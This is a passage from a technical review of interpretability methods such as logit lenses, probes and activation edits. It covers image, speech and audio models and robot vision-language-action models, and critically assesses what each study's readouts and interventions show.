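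VELens scored between 0.87 and 0.97 for the three kinds of property, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It matched or beat linear probes trained on the activations. So for common colours, materials and shapes, rankings within a short list of words can hold about as much usable information as a probe finds, even if the top word overall is a comma.

When the models answered wrongly, the probes found evidence for both the object and the right property in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be wrong, the study also derives a lower bound. If the evidence really is missing in some share of errors, the probe should miss it in most of those cases. The study estimates how often by adding noise to the object, on the assumption that the probe misses absent evidence at least as often as it misses evidence in the noisy pictures. This gives:

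share of utilisation failures ≥ 1 − (miss rate on original pictures / miss rate on noisy pictures)

The bound is 77.5% for LLaVA, which corresponds to miss rates of about 16% and 69%, and 61.0% for Qwen. Both bounds would be too high if the assumption failed, for instance if the probe often predicted a property from the surroundings in the same pictures where the model had not encoded it.

A probe may also find evidence for both the right answer and a wrong one. For example, it could detect both red and green in an image of a red car with a green stripe. If the model then picked the wrong colour, "unused" would be a poor description of the evidence for the right one. Timing may also matter, because evidence for colours and objects in Qwen rose sharply only near the end of the model, which may leave few layers that can use it to produce the answer.

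The study therefore tested whether the model could use the evidence by increasing attention from every text token to the object's patches in all layers. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained. The method also amplifies everything on those patches, so it can't show that the model used the particular content that VELens had read as "yellow".

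### Changing the activation to test for use

Some words read out from text models also make no difference to the task. For example, the name of a language appeared in the Jacobian lens whether or not the model needed it. An intervention can test whether this is true of a word in an image readout, but what the result shows depends on the intervention.

Replacing whole patches shows that a model uses something in them. When Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens on an object and its border, 87% of LLaVA's correct answers to questions such as "What is on the bed?" became wrong. On direct yes-or-no questions, only 51% did, which fits a bias toward answering "yes". But a patch on a dog also encodes fur, colour and position, so replacing it can't show that the model relied on the part that the lens decodes as "dog".

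Neo and colleagues also tested how information about the object reaches the last position in the prompt by preventing that position from attending to the object's patches. Blocking this attention in the middle to late layers reduced accuracy to 82% of its original level, and blocking it in all layers reduced accuracy to 67%. The model evidently gets some of the information directly from those patches in the middle to late layers. Since most of the accuracy remained, information must also reach the last position by other routes, perhaps through the words of the question.

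Testing a particular word requires changing its direction and leaving the rest of the activation alone. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* exchanged the strengths of "dog" and "cat" at the prompt and image positions. Before the exchange, LLaVA described a Dalmatian standing on a grassy field. Afterwards, it described a cat with black and white spots. A cup beside another dog was unaffected, and swapping two unrelated words at the same strength did nothing. This is good evidence that later layers respond to the direction for "dog". However, an exact exchange produced only a tie between the two animals, and the answer flipped fully at 1.25 to 1.5 times that strength. The word's own direction therefore seems to carry only part of what makes the model say "dog".

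Huang and Wang replaced "Canada" with "Australia" inside Qwen3-VL-8B while it processed an image of a Canadian flag. The model then named the country as Australia but still gave Ottawa as the capital. The capital changed to Canberra only when they replaced the activation's component along 25 directions per country, chosen from the whole vocabulary to reconstruct the activation. In a larger test, replacing five such directions per country switched the answer to the other country's capital on nearly every question, while replacing about eight forms of the country's name did so on fewer than half. Much of what the model uses to find the capital lies along directions other than the country's name, which is the easiest part to read.

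They also separated two meanings of "use". A component is sufficient if adding it to the model's activations for a plain grey image produces the right answer. It is necessary if replacing it with the grey image's version makes a right answer wrong. With 35 directions per country, the component was sufficient in about 85% of cases, but both necessary and sufficient in only 15%. The model seems to have several routes from the flag to the capital. A word can therefore fail a removal test even though the model uses it, because another route can still produce the answer.

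A convincing test would edit the word at the patch where the lens found it, keep the edit within the range of normal activations, and compare its effect with that of editing unrelated words. It would also have to use the specific question being studied, since LLaVA used the dog in a picture to choose between a dog and a lamp but still said yes when asked about the lamp. LatentLens found a fitting word for 68% of visual tokens, but Krojer and colleagues did not study whether these words affect what a model does, so the share with a fitting word that the model also uses could be much lower.

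## Speech and sound: what was said and how it was said

A recording of someone saying "I'm fine" contains two words, along with the speaker's voice, accent, pitch, pace and perhaps mood, and it may also pick up a dog barking outside. A vocabulary readout should work best on the words because a spoken word, unlike an image patch, has a correct written form, which the vocabulary usually contains, whole or in pieces. The manner of speaking has at best a rough label, such as "sad", and a short list of words can't give exact pitch or timing. The word "dog" identifies the source of the bark but doesn't describe the sound.

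### Spoken words as text

In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models that had not been trained to transcribe speech. These models convert sound into units from a fixed set, and their vocabulary includes both these speech units and text tokens. They train on sentences that switch between speech and text. When one of the models processed speech, the logit lens gave mostly speech units in the first layers, text tokens from about layer 2 to layer 25, and speech units again at the end.

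The lens often produced the word being spoken. In the best model, the spoken word was among the lens's top ten tokens for 62% of the words in a set of short synthetic sentences. A version of LatentLens scored 68% and a trained probe 88%. These scores are generous because a word counted if it appeared in any layer at any point while it was being spoken, but unspoken words of similar frequency scored much lower. Some of the lens's errors resembled mishearings, such as "line" for "lime" and "pack" partway through "Pakistan".

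Training matters here, as it did for images. Of two models that started from a pretrained text model, the one then trained on sentences that mixed speech and text scored 49% with the logit lens, while the one trained on speech and text only separately scored 4%.

Other systems take in speech through an encoder and a connector. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared the connector's output in three such systems with the language model's input embeddings, using cosine similarity after subtracting the average embedding. Most of the nearest tokens were English, whatever the language of the recording. In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, they often matched the meaning of the spoken word. In one example, "die" was near the French "mort" ("dead"), and "Sunday" was near "mardi" ("Tuesday"). In Phi-4-Multimodal, the nearest tokens more often matched the sound,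 such as "es", "PO", "ce" and "base" for the French "possible". The researchers suspect that the difference arises because SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which also learned to translate speech into English.

At most about half of the words could be deciphered from the nearest tokens, even though the test was lenient. A word counted as transliterated if the tokens contained more than half of its sounds in order, which unrelated tokens will sometimes do by chance. A trained probe identified 70% of words from Qwen2-Audio's connector output. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that the vectors encode some words that can't be read from the nearest tokens.

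### AudioLens: gender, language, emotion and animals

*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) looked for properties that a transcript leaves out. It covered three audio-language models (DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio) and four attributes: the speaker's gender, the language, the speaker's emotion, and the animal making a sound. Each attribute had 500 recordings and a fixed list of labels, from two for gender to nine for animals.

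The prompt ended with a phrase such as "The speaker's emotion is", and the researchers applied the logit lens at the word "is". They then compared only the probabilities of the listed labels:

score at layer ℓ = share of recordings where the correct label has the highest probability of all the labels

Suppose that at some layer "the" has a probability of 30%, "sad" 0.04% and "happy" 0.03%, with the other emotions lower. This layer counts as correct for a sad recording, even though "sad" would not be among the top five tokens. Guessing would score 50% for gender and 11% for animals.

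To estimate the depth at which a model settles an attribute, the researchers averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by how far its score exceeded 1.2 times the chance rate:

critical layer = sum of (layer number × margin) / sum of margins

The table gives the critical layer, rounded, and the accuracy of the final prediction. All three language models have 32 layers.

| Model | Gender | Language | Emotion | Animal |
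|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 24; 85% | 26; 92% | 29; 34% | 28; 19% |
| Qwen-Audio | 26; 67% | 28; 89% | 31; 43% | 29; 68% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 24; 86% | 29; 90% | 30; 64% | 28; 89% |

Emotion settles last in every model. Yang and colleagues also found that attributes that settle earlier tend to be identified more accurately, perhaps because more layers remain to use the information. The correlation was −0.75 for DeSTA2. For the other two models, it was significant only when gender was excluded, which left nine data points per model. DeSTA2 also receives a transcript of the speech, so it may not need the sound to identify the language.

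When a model answered correctly, the score generally rose with depth. When it answered wrongly, the score peaked at some middle or late layer and then fell sharply, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that later layers degrade information the model already had. Part of this contrast follows from the definition of a wrong answer. The correct label loses at the last layer, so the score has to end at zero. Even random guesses at the middle layers would produce a fall, so the important measure is how far the peak rises above chance.

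An intervention on DeSTA2 gives better evidence. For animal sounds, the researchers found the layer with the highest score among wrong answers and added its activation back in five layers later. Accuracy on new recordings, which had been low, rose by 16.3% in relative terms. Randomly chosen layers helped much less, so in this one case the lens located information that the model could use.

The researchers also blocked the last position from attending to the audio. Scores dropped in most cases, so the model was still retrieving the attribute from the audio at that position. AudioLens therefore mostly shows the model forming its answer at a text position. It also can't reveal a property missing from its list, so it has to label a bored or sarcastic voice as angry, disgusted, fearful, happy or sad.

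### What probes recover and the text omits

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to Whisper and Qwen2-Audio in *Beyond Transcription*. Whisper has an audio encoder and a text decoder, each with 32 layers. In the decoder, the logit lens gave the eventual token a low probability until about layer 20, then a sharply rising one. From about layer 25, the other leading candidates also sounded more like that token. These results show at which layers Whisper selects a word, but they don't describe the speaker's voice.

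Probes on Whisper's encoder recovered information about the speaker's voice. The best one identified the speaker's gender in 94.6% of recordings, while Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same kind of encoder, answered correctly in 87.8% when asked. Another probe separated clean recordings from noisier or more difficult ones with 90% accuracy. The accent result is less certain because the main text reports 97% at layer 22 for four accents, but the appendix lists 79% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25, so a peak of 97% between them looks odd.

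The gap is widest for speaking style. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of four speakers saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, confused and whispered. They trained probes on three speakers and tested them on the fourth, then asked the models to describe the tone.

| Property and model | Trained probe | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|
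| Gender, Whisper encoder and Qwen2-Audio's answers | 94.6% | 87.8% |
| Seven speaking styles, Qwen2-Audio | 78–80% throughout the language model | 19.7% |
| Seven speaking styles, Qwen2.5-Omni | 81% falling to 74% | 53.7% |

Guessing among the seven styles would score 14.3%. Qwen2-Audio described the tone almost entirely from the words, and for 31% of the sentences it gave the same tone for all seven deliveries. Qwen2.5-Omni, which also learned to generate speech, repeated the same tone across all seven for under 1% of the sentences.

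The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a probe learns the researchers' categories from labelled examples and the models had to guess them. Qwen2.5-Omni described one sad recording as "sleepy", which the scoring counts as an error. But slow, quiet speech does sound sleepy, so the model had evidently picked up something about the delivery. Having to guess the categories doesn't explain Qwen2-Audio's errors, because its answers barely changed with the delivery.

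*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that Qwen2-Audio's activations also retain information about quantities such as loudness and pitch. At layer 31, trained probes still explained 86% of the variation in energy, which is closely related to loudness, and 48% of the variation in pitch. The logit lens did poorly even on the words, since at its best layer only 23% of its tokens appeared in the transcript.

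Vocabulary vectors can carry tone of voice. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, built a connector that turns each short slice of speech into a weighted average of 16 word embeddings, with nothing added. The full model recognised emotions with 84.3% accuracy. A probe given only the tokens the connector had picked, without their weights or order, reached 63%, compared with 24% for always guessing the most common emotion. Yet only 0.08% of the sets of 16 tokens included a word for an emotion. The model had learned to use the vocabulary as a code for emotion, but most of the frequent tokens were unrelated fragments, so reading them as ordinary words would have revealed almost nothing about the speaker's mood.

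### The Encoder Lens

Whisper's encoder has no vocabulary of its own, so Glazer and colleagues use the decoder to interpret its activations. Their Encoder Lens takes the activations from an intermediate encoder layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation, and passes them to the decoder, skipping the remaining encoder layers. The decoder then produces a whole passage of text.

For Whisper, layers 0 to 22 mostly gave empty strings or punctuation. Somewhat later layers sometimes gave fluent sentences that began correctly and then departed from the recording. For example, a recording that starts "Yes, I need repose" came out at layer 26 as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Around layers 27 to 30 the text often repeated in loops, and only the last two layers gave good transcripts. The gender probe did best at layer 25, so the activations held information about the speaker at depths where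 the decoder produced nothing useful or text that did not match the recording.

For 390 of 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese, Qwen2-Audio's decoder produced "Kids are talking by the door" from at least one encoder layer. The sentence probably comes from a collection of acted emotional speech in the training data. The decoder had learned to decode only the encoder's final output, and when given unfamiliar input, it produced a memorised sentence in good English that contained no information about the recording.

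Even a finished transcript can contain a likelier word in place of the one spoken. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit better. Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Mixing activations from white noise into encoder components corrected 85% of Whisper's errors and 68% of Qwen2-Audio's. The bias towards likelier words must therefore arise partly in the encoder, before the model produces any text.

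### Reading numbers instead of words

A scale can express degrees that words lack. In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied sound symbolism, the tendency to hear an invented word like "bouba" as round and "kiki" as pointed. They played 536 such words to Qwen3-Omni, asked it to rate each from 1 to 7 for roundness and for pointedness, and used the logit lens to read the probabilities of the seven digits just before the answer. They did the same with pictures of 90 shapes.

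No digit stood out until the last four to six layers. Low digits then stood out for the shapes that people rated low, and high digits for those they rated high. For the sounds, the low-rated and high-rated groups stayed mixed almost to the last layer. The model's final ratings showed the same difference, correlating with human ratings at 0.94 for shapes but only 0.47 for sounds. The reliability of the human ratings would allow a correlation of up to 0.84 for sounds.

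Human judgements depended most on spectral tilt, which describes how a sound's energy is divided between low and high frequencies. Qwen3-Omni's ratings barely followed it. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the models encode little of the acoustic structure that people rely on. But they inferred this from the ratings, and the digits at the last position reflect only the answer the model is preparing. The model might encode spectral tilt at the audio positions but not use it, as happens with speaking style in Qwen2-Audio. Training a probe for spectral tilt on those positions would help to establish whether the model fails to encode it or just doesn't use it.

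### Sound without speech

The evidence on sounds other than speech is thin. AudioLens covers nine animals. Glazer and colleagues trained probes on Whisper's decoder to tell speech from other sounds, such as noise and everyday sound events. They chose non-speech sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. Probes on layers 10 to 28 made no errors on the test recordings, so those layers contained information that the sounds were not speech, even though Whisper transcribed them as words.

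None of these studies applies a vocabulary readout to music, or to environmental sounds other than the animal calls. We can't tell from them whether a model's activations for a violin would be read out as "violin", let alone whether any words would correspond to a rhythm, a chord or the distance of a siren.

### One sentence, said two ways

Suppose someone says "That went well" once sincerely and once sarcastically. The correct transcript is the same for both, so a readout that recovers only the words can't distinguish the sincere remark from the sarcastic one.

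Sarcasm does not always sound the same. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Hear What They Expect* that sarcastic lines in English sitcoms tended to be lower in pitch and longer, with louder peaks. In Mandarin stand-up comedy, the main signs were longer pauses and more rises and falls in pitch. Sound alone can support a fair guess at whether a line is sarcastic. *ProSarc* (2026), a detector trained only on audio, scored 75.3 out of 100 on the English clips, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Of the 50 clips with the lowest confidence scores, 24% needed visual cues.

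The most promising method is a probe trained on pairs of recordings in which the same speaker says the same sentence both ways, and tested on new speakers and new sentences. A logit lens might also work if it compared the recordings directly:

contrast = [score("sarcastic") − score("sincere")] in the sarcastic recording − the same difference in the sincere recording

Suppose "sarcastic" and "sincere" score 1.2 and 2.0 in the sarcastic recording, and 0.4 and 2.1 in the sincere one. "Sincere" ranks higher both times, so the ranking would miss the sarcasm. But the score for "sarcastic" minus the score for "sincere" is −0.8 in the first recording and −1.7 in the second, which gives a contrast of 0.9. Subtracting the second difference from the first cancels whatever the sentence itself adds to the scores. The contrast would have to be positive for most pairs of recordings, and larger than the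 contrast for unrelated pairs of words.

Even then, the readout might be detecting an expressive voice rather than sarcasm. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen's Omni models associate sarcasm with high pitch and irregular pauses, although neither marks sarcasm in either collection. When the researchers changed only the pitch and pauses in sincere recordings, the models classified up to 60% of them as sarcastic. A readout that detects sarcasm would have to stay low for these altered recordings and rise for sarcasm delivered in a flat, low voice.

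What a probe finds also depends on who supplied its labels. Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, synthesised 24 neutral sentences in eight deliveries, varying speed, loudness and pitch movement. Human listeners rated the loud versions as more sarcastic, while Qwen3-Omni gave higher ratings to the slow ones, and the two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated. A probe trained on the listeners' ratings might detect loudness in the activations even if the model never uses loudness to judge sarcasm. To test whether the model uses what the probe finds, researchers could shift the activations of the sincere recording along the probe's direction and ask the model whether the speaker was pleased. If it does, the answer should change from yes to no, and an equally large shift in an unrelated direction should not change it.

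## Robot actions: when the output is not language

A tone of voice usually has at least a rough name, such as "sarcastic", but no word stands for a robot arm moving its gripper 4 millimetres left and 1 millimetre down while turning it slightly. Researchers can still apply vocabulary readouts to the vision-language-action models (VLAs) that control such arms, because these models contain a language model. The meaning of the readout depends on how the VLA outputs movements.

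### Movements as codes

Some VLAs reuse rare vocabulary tokens as codes for movement. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, outputs seven tokens for each step: three for the gripper's change in position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Each token stands for one of 256 ranges of values.

*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) describes a finer code. The model scales each number in an action to between −1 and 1, then replaces it with one of 2,048 token IDs from near the end of the vocabulary, each of which stands for a range of values. If the ranges are equally wide, each covers about 0.001, and 0.428 falls in the 1,463rd. A logit lens at that position would show whatever string the tokenizer had assigned to the ID, perhaps a fragment of a rare word, and the reader would need a codebook to translate it into an action value.

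With the codebook, the readout can be more informative than words. If the top five tokens all stood for values near 0.43, that would show that the model's predictions had narrowed to almost a single movement. If some stood for values near 0.4 and others for values near −0.4, the predictions might be split between two ways around an obstacle. The reader also has to know which of the seven numbers the token position holds and how the scale converts to millimetres. Some codes are harder to look up, such as those of π0-FAST, a model from Physical Intelligence. It compresses a whole stretch of movement by describing it as a sum of waves, so a single token need not correspond to any one position of the arm.

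Discrete action codes are also fragile. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced OpenVLA's activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions that captured 87–96% of the variance. The robot then failed every task, except when they replaced activations at the last layer. They attribute the failures to small errors that make the model choose a different code and then accumulate over the seven tokens that encode each action. In OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs continuous numbers, the robot could still succeed in 99.2% of runs.

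### Movements without a vocabulary

Continuous models have no codes to look up. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two of them, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. In both, a vision-language model called the backbone processes the camera images and the instruction. A separate module, the action expert, takes information from the backbone through attention and generates a short sequence of movements called an action chunk.

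Developers train the expert by flow matching. They mix a demonstrated chunk x₁ with random noise x₀:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

Here t lies between 0 and 1. The expert learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. To control the robot, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions for a few steps.

A logit lens on the backbone can still return words, which may describe the scene or the task. The lens can't be applied directly to the action expert, which uses its own coordinates and has no unembedding matrix. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that VLAs have no ready-made equivalent of that matrix for physical quantities.

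The expert does have an output head, and Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, apply it early, as the logit lens does with W_U:

action lens(h) = current noisy chunk + step size × output head(h)

The result is a set of movement coordinates for each layer. Jiang and colleagues kept the scene and the noise fixed, changed the instruction, and measured how far these coordinates shifted. A random sentence generally caused the largest shift, the name of another visible object a smaller one, and the name of an absent object the smallest. They used one successful run per model. The size of a shift also doesn't show whether the arm would move toward the named object.

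When the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, π0.5 went for that object in only 13% of simulated trials and for the original one in 86.5%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 1.3% and 96.5%. Yet probes on the instruction's activations identified the newly named object almost perfectly, which is not very surprising, since the object's name is part of the text at those positions. A probe could therefore read "milk" throughout the backbone while the arm reaches for the ketchup.

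### Reading "slow" in a robot's weights

In models with action codes, words and movements belong to one vocabulary, so researchers can compare them directly. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenVLA and π0-FAST in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They projected the feed-forward blocks' value vectors onto the vocabulary, as Geva, Caciularu and colleagues had done with GPT-2.

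They sampled ten value vectors from each of the 18 layers of π0-FAST and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0-FAST started from. As in that work, they counted a vector as patterned if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens had something in common. The tokens could be related in meaning, as with "tough", "strength" and "strongest", or share something superficial, such as all being action codes. Patterned vectors were about equally common in both models, so robot training had not erased the words, even though π0-FAST outputs only action codes.

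People find some patterns even in random vectors, but Häon and colleagues did not apply the rule to random vectors. The comparison between the two models is therefore more reliable than the share of patterned vectors in either one.

Action codes made up at least a few per cent of the vectors' top 100 tokens in every layer, and their share was highest in the last. Häon and colleagues conclude that the models refine their movements from the earliest layers, without clearly separating working out the task from working out the control. When they compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned for a particular robot, nearly all of the most significant differences were in action codes.

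To see whether the words matter for movement, they fixed the strength of chosen value vectors. A feed-forward block normally outputs a weighted sum:

output = sum over i of f_i(x) v_i

The weight f_i(x) depends on the input x, but the researchers replaced it with a constant for a chosen cluster of vectors v_i.

Researchers hand-picked "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 vectors and activated them in OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks, with ten runs per task. With the fast clusters active, the end of the arm moved 27.73% further on average than with the slow ones, and 148.54% further in the most extreme configuration. This comparison doesn't show which cluster changed the movement, or whether the robot still completed its tasks.

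The size of the effect also varied widely. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, ranged from −0.091 to 1.419 over ten comparisons. The highest value is a large effect, but the lowest is practically zero and, if d is fast minus slow, in the wrong direction. Häon and colleagues still report p < 0.001 for every comparison. With 100 pairs of runs, a d of 0.09 on the paired differences would give a t-value of only about 0.9, which is far from significant. Unless they calculated d in some other way, they probably counted individual time steps as separate observations. That would overstate the evidence, because successive steps of one movement are similar.

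Another simulated test used "up" clusters selected by an algorithm. Activating vectors from the later half of the model moved the arm by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.007 for the earlier half. But the researchers measured movement along the Y axis, whereas Jeong and colleagues, who used the same set of tasks, record height as the z coordinate. Unless the two papers label their axes differently, the arm may have moved sideways.

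### The tests on a physical arm

Häon and colleagues also fine-tuned π0-FAST for a UR5 robot arm. They recorded 75 demonstrations of the arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket at three heights, and 120 of it carrying a toy seal to a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. For each of "low", "high", "slow" and "fast", they chose the six value vectors whose top ten tokens contained the most matching keywords, and set their strength to 10.

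Over ten runs per condition, the "low" vectors gave the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference compared with no intervention, possibly because the model's normal movement was already high and fast. A set of six random vectors also had little effect. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than activating the vectors. The paper presents these results only as box plots, without exact effect sizes.

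In the speed test, the researchers ran every version of the model on the same camera images, but the arm executed only the unsteered actions. The result shows that the "slow" vectors shorten the next predicted steps, but not what would happen if the arm followed those steps to the plate.

### From the word "slow" to slowness

The product of a value vector with W_U shows only that the vector promotes the word "slow". If the vector represents slowness, the model should also add more of it when the arm is moving slowly, and later layers should respond to it by slowing the arm. The intervention tests how later layers respond, but Häon and colleagues did not check when the model itself uses the vector. They could check this with their demonstrations at three speeds, since f_i(x) should be larger in the slow ones.

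The intervention could also work without any concept of slowness. One of the six "slow" vectors has four action codes among its top ten tokens. Activating it raises those codes' scores directly, and if the codes stand for small movements, the arm will slow down regardless of how later layers use the vector. Repeating the test after removing the part of the vector that affects the codes' scores would distinguish between the two explanations.

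The hand-picked clusters also make the label less certain. To find the "slow" vectors, the researchers searched for both "slow" and "safe", and three of the six vectors they chose are mainly about safety. Two of the six "fast" vectors are about risk. The intervention might therefore change caution more than speed. Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

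The random set shows that activating any six vectors isn't enough to produce this effect. But the researchers drew only one random set, used it for the whole evaluation, and describe no such control for the simulations. Several sets of vectors for unrelated words, matched for layer and length, would give a stronger comparison. Grant and colleagues report that Jin and colleagues (2026) were unable to steer a VLA by meaning through its feed-forward blocks, which also raises doubts about how far the method generalises.

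Selecting vectors by their top words also excludes every vector that no word describes. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors, and the clusters contained at most a few dozen of them. One of the vectors without a clear pattern in π0-FAST has top tokens such as "maneu", "shenan" and "affor". It may do nothing useful, or it may help to control the wrist. Activating a sample of such vectors and measuring the robot's movement would show how much of the control comes from vectors that words don't describe.

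A more generous labelling rule doesn't solve this problem. Grant and colleagues matched the feed-forward neurons of π0.5's backbone to lists of words. In the last layer, 40% matched motion verbs, 18% objects, 18% the state of the gripper, 14% directions and 7% spatial relations. Together these categories cover about 97% of the neurons, so we can't use this method to find the neurons that have no good label.

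### Which words affect the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions for 10,000 time steps from recorded simulator demonstrations in five ways: they substituted synonyms, used more general words, reversed directions (such as "right" for "left"), named objects that were not in the scene, and deleted the text. They then measured how much each layer of the action expert contributed to the resulting change in prediction error. Activation patching measures this exactly by running the model on the altered instruction while restoring the original activation at one layer. Attribution patching needs less computation and estimates the same effect from gradients.

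Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T the effect was about the same as that of using a synonym. This agrees with the target-replacement trials, in which changing the object usually didn't change what either model did.

The results for GR00T are more reliable than those for π0.5. The correlation between the estimates and the exact measurements was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

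In GR00T, reversing a direction barely changed the overall arrangement of the activations but had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement. A short list of top words might easily miss such a change.

Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right", a model that interprets the change correctly and one whose output is only disrupted by it will both predict movements that differ from the demonstration. The study therefore supports their claim that language influences the action, but it doesn't show that the model interprets the language correctly.

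### A task in the backbone, a path in the expert

Words seem to describe the backbone's representations better than the expert's. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction to π0.5 with filler text and added a single direction, derived from the real instruction, at an early layer of the backbone. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction. The added direction in the backbone therefore selects the task, which the instruction names.

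The researchers recorded the expert's activations during one task and inserted them into π0.5 while its input showed the scene for another. By their measure, which compares the directions of the movements, the arm followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Inserting random vectors of the same length gave results close to chance. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, where chance is about 50%.

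In another experiment, on a physical arm, the object was moved 10–15 centimetres from its place in the recording. With the inserted activations, the gripper went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air or on whatever was there. Reading such an activation as "plushie" would correctly name the recorded task but miss that the activation encodes a path to a fixed place, regardless of where the plushie is.

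### What averaging removes

Averaging activations can also remove details of a movement before anyone tries to name them. π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, and each layer of its action expert has one activation per action. Researchers often average these activations across the 50 positions to get a single vector to interpret. To test how much this loses, Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on individual positions and on averages, then ran the robot on the reconstructed activations. When they reconstructed an average, they used the same vector at every position. The table gives the share of simulated tasks completed.

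| Model | Original activations | Rebuilt position by position | Rebuilt from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

In π0.5, averaging removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The autoencoder still explained more than 95% of the variance. That score measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the average, so it can't reflect what averaging removed.

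Averaging activations does not harm VLAs in general, since three of the five models did about as well or better with averages. The collapse in OpenVLA-OFT also disappeared when the researchers kept the part of each activation that the autoencoder had not captured. But even when an autoencoder reconstructs activations well, a description may omit what the robot needs. Averaging π0.5's activations before looking for the nearest words loses the order of the movement.

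### Recovering shape, timing and force

Developers have tried using words for the movements themselves. Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, list eight kinds of output, including language, code, trajectories and raw actions. They expect language to remain essential for splitting a task into steps, but consider it not expressive enough to become the main way of describing motion. Reading a robot model's representations as words will probably also work better for the steps of a task than for the motions.

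The easiest way to get the shape of a planned path is from the model's own output head, which returns coordinates. Two paths must then be compared geometrically. Grant and colleagues did this with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time to align two paths before measuring the distance between them. By this measure, 87% of the paths with inserted activations were closer to the recorded task than to the task the robot was supposed to do. On long tasks, the figure was only 46%, a difference that the step-by-step comparison had not shown.

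Jeong and colleagues use a mathematical description of shape called a path signature. Its simplest terms add up the movement along each axis. The next terms also depend on order:

S(right, up) = ∫∫ over t₁ < t₂ of right(t₁) · up(t₂) dt₁ dt₂

If an arm moves one unit right and then one unit up, this term is 1. If it moves up first and then right, the term is 0, even though the arm ends in the same place.

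They combined such terms with OpenVLA-OFT's activations to predict how a given chunk of actions would move two mugs. On new episodes, the probe explained 90–98% of the variation in how far the mugs moved. A probe for the mugs' current positions explained 58–97%, depending on the mug and the axis. The activations therefore carry information about the effects of an action as well as the present scene, at least in the one simulated task tested. Because the researchers supply the path as an input, the probe predicts the path's effects but does not recover its shape from the activations.

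Decoding a quantity with a probe didn't automatically give control over it. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction produced at most about three-quarters of the possible effect. When the researchers also accounted for how the output head turns activations into actions, the quantity rose steadily in 138 of 140 test states.

The output head can also give the planned timing of a grasp. Suppose a robot carries out ten actions per second and the gripper value switches from open to closed at the 12th action in a chunk. The gripper is then due to close in about 1.2 seconds. But the gripper can close without touching the object, as the trials with the displaced object showed. To find out whether the model predicts contact, researchers would have to train a probe on the moments when the gripper touched something, and include trials where it closed on nothing.

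Information about timing may lie in small differences between successive activations. Grant and colleagues trained another set of autoencoders to give neighbouring time steps similar codes. In four of the five models, the cosine similarity between neighbouring codes rose to between 0.94 and 0.997. In all five, the robots completed fewer tasks with these autoencoders than with the ordinary position-by-position ones. A list of top words would probably not change with such small differences between activations.

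Force is the least explored of the three. Jeong and colleagues mention contact force as worth reading, but neither they nor the other studies discussed here measure it. The actions in these simulations specify changes in position and rotation, and the gripper's state, so the output head does not produce a force value. How hard the gripper presses also depends on the motor controller and the object. A probe trained on force sensor readings could test whether the activations predict force. A readout of "gentle" would not give the force in newtons, which is needed to tell whether a glass would break.

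## Reading with sentences instead of single tokens

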